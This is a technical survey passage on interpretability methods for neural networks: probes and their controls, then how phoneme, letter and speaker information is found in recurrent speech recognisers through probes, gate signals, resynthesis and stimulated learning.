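Researchers now use these tests mostly on Transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the answer to the worry that a probe's accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity. Researchers have also adapted control tasks to new shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

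Researchers are still theorizing about why linear probes work as well as they do in deep nonlinear networks. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the many successful examples are descriptive, and offers an explanation based on the architecture's constraints.

Newer models also show a gap between what a probe can recover and what the network uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all four models tested, linear methods could recover relations such as the broader category that a word belongs to. In one of the models, Qwen3 14B, changing the corresponding directions gave little control over the words it predicted. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A probe was informative across the first 16 layers, but intervening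 had by far the clearest effect in one of them, which the probe could not identify.

A probe's weights do not show what the model uses either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe that separates true statements from false ones into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The features most aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour. Adding statistics on how active each feature was improved the selection considerably, but they still had to remove features to find out which ones mattered.

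A network can also use information that a linear probe can barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied Transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, linear probes could barely read the count from the states for the parts of the image that contain objects, yet swapping those states between pictures changed the model's answer. In the last layers, the probes read the count accurately from the same parts, but swapping had little effect, apparently because the model no longer passed that information to the place where it forms its answer.

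## Looking inside recurrent speech models

A character-level language model receives the letters that a memory signature tests for, but a speech recogniser receives only sound. Software turns the recording into a series of short frames, usually one every 10 milliseconds, and each frame is a vector of the energy at different frequencies. At 150 words a minute, people speak about 15 characters a second, so a character lasts nearly seven frames on average, and nothing in the sound marks where one letter ends and the next begins.

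Letters also differ from *phonemes*, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. "Bought" has six letters but three phonemes. To test whether a state encodes a letter or a phoneme, researchers need to know which frames correspond to it. In TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, people marked the boundaries by hand. For other recordings, researchers use *forced alignment*, in which a conventional recogniser uses the audio and transcript to work out the most likely timing.

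Many recognisers learn without such timing. One training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), makes the network output a letter or a blank at every frame. A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "cc-aa-t" and "-c-att" both become "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the output sequences that reduce to the right transcript. Other recognisers use attention to find the relevant stretch of audio for each letter.

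### Listen, Attend and Spell

*Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) presented an attention-based speech recogniser whose encoder and decoder are trained together. The encoder, called the *listener*, is a stack of bidirectional LSTMs, and the decoder, called the *speller*, is a two-layer LSTM.

The listener's bottom layer takes one step per frame. Each of the three layers above it joins neighbouring pairs of outputs from the layer below, which halves the number of steps. By the top layer, 1,000 frames have become 125 steps of 80 milliseconds each. Without this pyramid, error rates were still much higher after a month of training.

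For each character, the speller compares its state s with every listener output h_u:

```
e_u     = φ(s) · ψ(h_u)
a_u     = exp(e_u) / Σ exp(e_v)
context = Σ a_u · h_u
```

Here φ and ψ are small trained networks, and the sum in the second line runs over all the listener's steps. After training, nearly all the weight falls on a few steps. The speller predicts the next character from the context and the characters it has already written. Without attention, the system memorised its training transcripts, even with three million recordings to learn from.

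On Google voice searches, the recogniser had a word error rate of 14.1%. This measure counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. Adding a separate language model lowered the error rate to 10.3%, compared with 8.0% for Google's best conventional system.

The attention weights also align letters with audio. For "how much would a woodchuck chuck", they moved steadily through the recording but spread out at "woodchuck", which sounds partly like "chuck". The weights show which listener outputs the speller uses. But because the listener is bidirectional, those outputs may contain information from other parts of the recording, the same problem Jain and Wallace suspected in text classifiers.

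### Memory signatures of the recogniser

Koppula and colleagues trained a Listen, Attend and Spell network on recordings of the *Wall Street Journal* and made memory signatures for three places in it, with letters as the targets. Recall was much stronger in the last encoder layer than in the first, and stronger still in the speller. Their language models had shown the reverse pattern between first and last layers.

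They concluded that deeper encoder layers accumulate information over a longer stretch of time. They also found it interesting that letters could be decoded from the encoder at all, since people often compare it to the acoustic model of a conventional recogniser, which deals with sounds. For the speller, they offered two explanations. It may accumulate more information about the past, or past letters may be easier to recover from it because, unlike the encoder, it works with letters.

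The second explanation follows almost directly from how the networks are built. The speller receives the letters it has already written, so recovering them is the same task as in a language model. The encoder receives no letters, so a decoder attached to its first layer must recognise speech from barely processed sound, while one attached to its last layer can use the recognition the encoder has already done. Recall can therefore rise with depth in the encoder even if the deeper layers retain no more of the sound. In a language model, the target is the network's own input, and deeper layers are further from it. The two trends are compatible because "recall" measures different things in the two networks.

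Koppula and colleagues chart lags in time steps but do not say how they aligned letters with the audio, and the meaning of a lag depends on that alignment. If they labeled each 10-millisecond frame with the letter spoken at that moment, the letter one step back would be the current letter about 85% of the time, at 15 characters a second. A decoder could then score well at lag 1 without any memory. At the top of a pyramid like Chan's, a step lasts slightly longer than an average letter, and ten lags cover 800 milliseconds instead of 100. Without knowing the alignment, one cannot tell how much of the difference between the layers comes from the length of a step.

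### Past and future phonemes

Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran an experiment much like a memory signature, but with a stated alignment. They studied two CTC recognisers, one for English and one for Arabic. Each had two convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring frames and frequencies, followed by five LSTM layers. Forced alignment gave every frame a phoneme and a letter. They then trained probes to identify the phoneme up to three places before or after the current one, so they measured lag in phonemes rather than frames.

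Accuracy fell only moderately for phonemes up to three places back, but sharply for even the next phoneme. The results were similar for letters. Belinkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their LSTMs reading in one direction only. But an earlier paper by two of them describes an English network of the same name and design as bidirectional, and a bidirectional network has already processed the later sounds. If that description is right, the asymmetry needs another explanation.

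Accuracy for the current phoneme rose through the LSTM layers and then dropped at the last one. Koppula's charts cover only the first and last encoder layers, so they could not have shown such a peak. The drop may occur because the top layer, which is closest to the output, encodes letters instead of sounds. The evidence for this is slight, because accuracy for letters also fell between the last two layers, though by less than for phonemes. On one English collection, the relative falls were 5.5% for phonemes and 4.4% for letters. In Arabic they were 12.9% and 10.6%.

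The team also gave the probes a window of seven frames on either side of the current one. On the same English collection, this raised accuracy by about 20 points in the first two LSTM layers but only 14 or 15 in the last three. The deeper states already contained more information about the surrounding sound, which fits Koppula's conclusion that the encoder gathers context in its deeper layers.

### Where phonemes are easiest to decode

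The earlier paper, *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Belinkov and Glass, 2017), used TIMIT's hand-marked boundaries. It compared a large recogniser, which had seven layers of plain recurrent units, with a smaller one, which had five LSTM layers. A probe with one hidden layer of 500 units assigned each frame to one of 60 sounds. Always guessing the most common sound, "s", would be right 7.25% of the time.

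Among the LSTM network's recurrent layers, the third gave the most accurate phoneme decoding, at 37.77%. The best recurrent layer in the larger network, the fifth, reached only 33.67%, even though that network recognised speech better (12% of words wrong against 15%). Belinkov and Glass suggest that the upper layers of the larger network mainly represent sequences of characters, while the layers below represent the sounds.

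Phoneme decoding accuracy changed most before the recurrent layers. The first convolution made phonemes easier to decode than from the raw frames, and the second made them much harder. Each convolution also halved the number of frames, so the probe for the second one had 233,916 training examples, compared with 988,012 for the raw input. When Belinkov and Glass ran the trained network without skipping frames, accuracy still dropped sharply at the second convolution but varied less across the recurrent layers. Part of the difference between layers therefore comes from the timing of the frames and the amount of training data for the probe.

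Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, studied a network trained without transcripts to match spoken descriptions to pictures. The speech is synthetic, and the network processes it with five layers of a recurrent unit closely related to the GRU. An attention layer then averages the output of these layers over time into one vector for the whole description.

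Besides training probes, they used a test that needs no trained decoder. The network processes three syllables, such as "be", "me" and "my". "Me" and "my" share a consonant, while "be" and "my" share nothing, so the vector for "my" should lie closer to that for "me". Guessing would be right half the time. Over 34,288 such triples, the results were:

| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input features | 0.72 |
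| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Final vector | 0.67 |

With every probe, phonemes were easiest to recover from the first two recurrent layers. This agreement is useful because the distance test cannot succeed by memorising, the problem that control tasks address. However, the distance test weights every direction of the state equally, so a layer could store phonemes accurately in a few directions and still score badly if larger differences in meaning dominate the distances.

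To see what replaces sound in the upper layers, Alishahi and colleagues took 25 pairs of synonyms and swapped one word for the other in spoken sentences. They then trained a classifier to identify which of the two words a sentence contained from the network's activity. Errors were rare at every recurrent layer but much more common with the final vector. The recurrent layers therefore keep much of the information about the form of words, and the attention layer removes much of it.

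Both studies found that phoneme information peaks and then declines, but at different depths. There is little reason to expect the peak at the same layer in both networks, because the recogniser has to produce spelling while the picture-matching network only has to capture meaning.

### Gates and phoneme boundaries

If a network processes speech phoneme by phoneme, its gates might change at phoneme boundaries. Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, looked for this in a text-to-speech LSTM by averaging its 256 forget gates at every 5-millisecond frame. The average peaked at phoneme boundaries and declined within each phoneme. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old value, so the network retained its previous state most strongly when a new phoneme began. We would expect the opposite if the network cleared its memory between phonemes.

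The input features included the identity of each phoneme and the position of the frame within it, so the gates could have followed the boundaries without learning to detect them. Wu and King acknowledge that this makes the match unsurprising. They also found that cell 120 had a correlation of 0.9 with the first of the numbers describing the output sound. This was the best match among 256 cells, and the network's state has to determine that output.

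Their stronger evidence comes from training new networks with parts left out. The table gives the distortion of the synthetic speech relative to real recordings (lower is better) and the choices of 30 listeners who compared each variant with the full LSTM.

| Network | Distortion | Preferred the variant | Preferred the full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 4.14 dB | | |
| No input gate | 4.18 dB | 42.3% | 46.7% |
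| No output gate | 4.14 dB | 47.8% | 40.7% |
| No forget gate | 4.68 dB | 20.3% | 74.3% |
| Forget gate only | 4.19 dB | 45.3% | 46.5% |

Only removing the forget gate made a significant difference to listeners. The last variant, which uses one gate for both keeping and writing, had half as many parameters in its recurrent layer as the full LSTM. Greff and colleagues had also found the forget gate essential, but in their experiments speech recognition also got worse without the other gates. Because Wu and King retrained every variant, their result shows that a network can learn to do without an input or output gate, but the full LSTM may still have used them.

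In *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Chung and Lee (2017) gave their networks only sound, so the input contained no marked boundaries. The networks learned to reproduce each frame, without labels. The researchers averaged a gate's activations over its 32 units, computed the change from each frame to the next, and placed a boundary wherever this change peaked above a threshold. They counted a boundary as correct if it lay within 20 milliseconds of one marked in TIMIT.

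The usual accuracy measures favour programs that place too many boundaries. A program that places one every 40 milliseconds finds 99.99% of the real boundaries. Wang and colleagues therefore used the *R-value*, which penalises extra boundaries and gives that program only 30.53 out of 100.

| Source of the boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.54 |
| Clustering of similar neighbouring frames | 81.61 |
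| LSTM forget gate | 79.15 |
| GRU reset gate | 78.94 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.75 |
| A boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |
| LSTM output gate | 61.97 |

The update gate did best, and its score fell only slightly, to 81.22, when the team added loud noise. But it beat clustering, which needs no neural network, by less than one point. The sound usually changes abruptly between phonemes, so a gate that responds to any abrupt change would mark most boundaries without representing phonemes. The LSTM's output gate did no better than placing boundaries at regular intervals. All the gate scores use the best threshold the team found, so they may be slightly too high.

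Gates are not necessary for such a signal either. *Towards Visually Grounded Sub-Word Speech Unit Discovery* (2019) found peaks in a convolutional layer, which has no gates, at the transitions between sounds. Its removal experiments suggested that the network relied on these peaks more than on other parts of the signal to recognise words. The gate studies did not include this test.

### How long LSTMs and GRUs hold on to sound

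*Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) compared the states of LSTM and GRU recognisers trained on *Wall Street Journal* recordings. Most LSTM cell values were near zero, but a few were above 10 or below −10. GRU values are limited to the range from −1 to 1, and most were close to one end or the other. Tang and colleagues concluded that an LSTM stores information in a few large values, while a GRU spreads it over the contrasts between many units.

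They then projected each layer's state into two dimensions and plotted its path as the network processed a sentence. The LSTM's paths were much smoother, which they took as a sign of longer memory. This is weak evidence, because the projection can distort distances. To test the idea more directly, they inserted a burst of noise into the recording and compared the cell values with those from the clean version. In the GRU, the difference disappeared after a few frames, but in some LSTM cells it lasted almost to the end of the sentence.

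The LSTM's longer memory did not make it a better recogniser. With four layers, the LSTM got 9.67% of words wrong and the GRU 9.32%. Tang and colleagues point out that a speech sound rarely lasts longer than 50 frames, so a network may gain little from remembering more and may also retain noise. In Koppula's language models, GRUs likewise had slightly worse recall than LSTMs.

Tang and colleagues also used the pictures to redesign the LSTM. A GRU updates its state as the last operation of each step, so they reordered the LSTM's top layer to update its cell last as well. The error rate fell from 9.67% to 9.10%, and the path became less smooth. But the change altered the order of computation as well as the apparent length of memory, so the result does not prove that shorter memory reduced the errors.

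### Turning hidden layers back into sound

A chart of phoneme accuracy shows only the properties that the researcher labelled. In *What does a network layer hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) trained decoders to reconstruct the sound from each layer's output, so that people could listen to what the layer had kept. Their speech recognisers had five bidirectional LSTM layers and were trained on 100 hours of audiobooks. One design also had four convolutional layers below the LSTM layers.

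For each layer, a separate four-layer network received the state at one frame and had to reproduce the 80 frequency values of the original sound at that frame. It received no other frames, so it had little chance to fill gaps from context by itself. A standard algorithm then converted the frequency values into audio.

Different speakers sounded increasingly alike in reconstructions from deeper layers. To measure this, Li and colleagues gave pairs of reconstructed recordings to a speaker-verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Its *equal error rate* is the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. This rate was 3.34% on the original recordings, and guessing would give 50%. The table covers the design with convolutional layers, trained on clean speech or with added noise, and tested on clean speech and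 on speech with noise as loud as the speech itself.

| Layer | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, noisy test | Noisy training, clean test | Noisy training, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 4.47% | 23.18% | 4.38% | 23.15% |
| Fourth convolution | 6.76% | 29.80% | 7.18% | 28.62% |
| First LSTM | 16.20% | 37.66% | 16.48% | 31.50% |
| Third LSTM | 32.87% | 44.56% | 30.03% | 34.91% |
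| Fifth LSTM | 48.12% | 48.13% | 48.07% | 46.22% |

The convolutions preserved most of the speaker's identity, but by the fifth LSTM layer almost none of it was left in the reconstructed sound. Human listeners asked to match a voice to one of two others also did much worse after the first LSTM layer.

The noise also disappeared with depth, mainly in the recogniser trained with noise. At the third LSTM layer, noise raised that recogniser's error by about 5 points, compared with 12 for the one trained on clean speech. In one example, background piano music was mostly gone from the reconstruction at the noise-trained recogniser's first LSTM layer, while the clean-trained recogniser's reconstruction still contained it.

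Removing the speaker and the noise makes sense for a network whose only task is to produce a transcript. It resembles Zhang and Bowman's finding that training made language models worse at preserving exact words. But the experiment may overstate how much information is lost. The decoders learned to minimise the average error in the sound, so if a state contains only weak information about the speaker, an average voice gives the lowest expected error. The verification system also learned from natural speech, so poor reconstructions may confuse it whoever is speaking. A probe trained to identify speakers directly from the states would show whether that weak information remains.

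### Training units to lie in readable regions

*Stimulated learning* changes how a network is trained, whereas the methods above examine it after training. In *Improving the interpretability of deep neural networks with stimulated learning*, Tan, Sim and Gales (2015) arranged the units of each layer in a two-dimensional grid and trained the network so that each speech sound would tend to activate its own region. Sim later worked with Koppula on memory signatures.

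Wu, Karanasou and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulated Deep Neural Network for Speech Recognition*, give the details of one version. A layer of 1,024 units becomes a grid of 32 by 32, and each phoneme gets a position on it, with similar-sounding phonemes close together. While the network processes a frame of phoneme p, the target for unit i depends on its distance from that phoneme's position:

```
target_i  ∝ exp(−distance(i, p)² / 2σ²)
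mismatch  = Σ target_i · log(target_i / activity_i)
objective = recognition error + η · mismatch
```

The targets add up to 1, as do the activities, and σ sets the size of the region. Before comparing the activities with the targets, the method multiplies each unit's activity by the strength of its connections to the next layer. Otherwise, a unit could appear active on the map while having almost no influence on the rest of the network. η sets the weight of the map relative to recognition.

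The tidier network also made fewer errors. On American broadcast news, the word error rate fell from 12.7% to 11.9% with η at 0.05, but only to 12.6% with η at 0.2. On Javanese telephone calls, the best setting reduced it from 60.5% to 60.0%. The map probably helps by discouraging the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

The regions are visible because training put them there, so they do not show how an ordinary recogniser arranges its units. But when Tan and colleagues suppressed the activity of a region, classification of the corresponding sound suffered more than classification of other sounds. Among the speech studies here, this is one of the few tests of whether a readable part of a network affects its output.

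These experiments used feed-forward networks, which carry no state between frames. In *Improving Interpretability and Regularisation in Deep Learning*, Wu, Gales and colleagues describe a more general form of the idea that they say could also apply to recurrent networks. In *Improving CTC Using Stimulated Learning for Sequence Modeling*, Heymann, Sim and Li applied the idea to recurrent recognisers, but to help them learn which letters tend to follow one another. A phoneme map would raise a new difficulty in a recurrent network, because the state has to represent earlier sounds as well as the current one, and a single active region leaves no obvious place for the earlier sounds.

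Krug and Stober (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, trained neighbouring filters in a convolutional recogniser to be similar. This constraint is looser than that of stimulated learning because it doesn't assign phonemes to places. They then examined whether filters that respond to the same phoneme had gathered in one region. Any such regions would be a finding about the network, since they were not set in advance as they are in stimulated learning.

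### Applying the methods to Transformers

Probes, the syllable test and resynthesis require only a vector for each stretch of audio, so they can also be used on Transformer speech recognisers. Gate signals can't be used on these models, but the GRUs that clean up speech on small devices still have them. Memory signatures have to be interpreted more carefully in Transformers, because a letter missing from the current vector may still be available from earlier ones.

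The loss of speaker identity is the finding most likely to carry over to other models, because it follows from training a network to produce only a transcript. A recogniser trained to also label who is speaking would be more likely to retain speaker information. The layer where phoneme information peaks is a poor predictor of where it peaks in other models, since it differed between two recurrent networks with different tasks.
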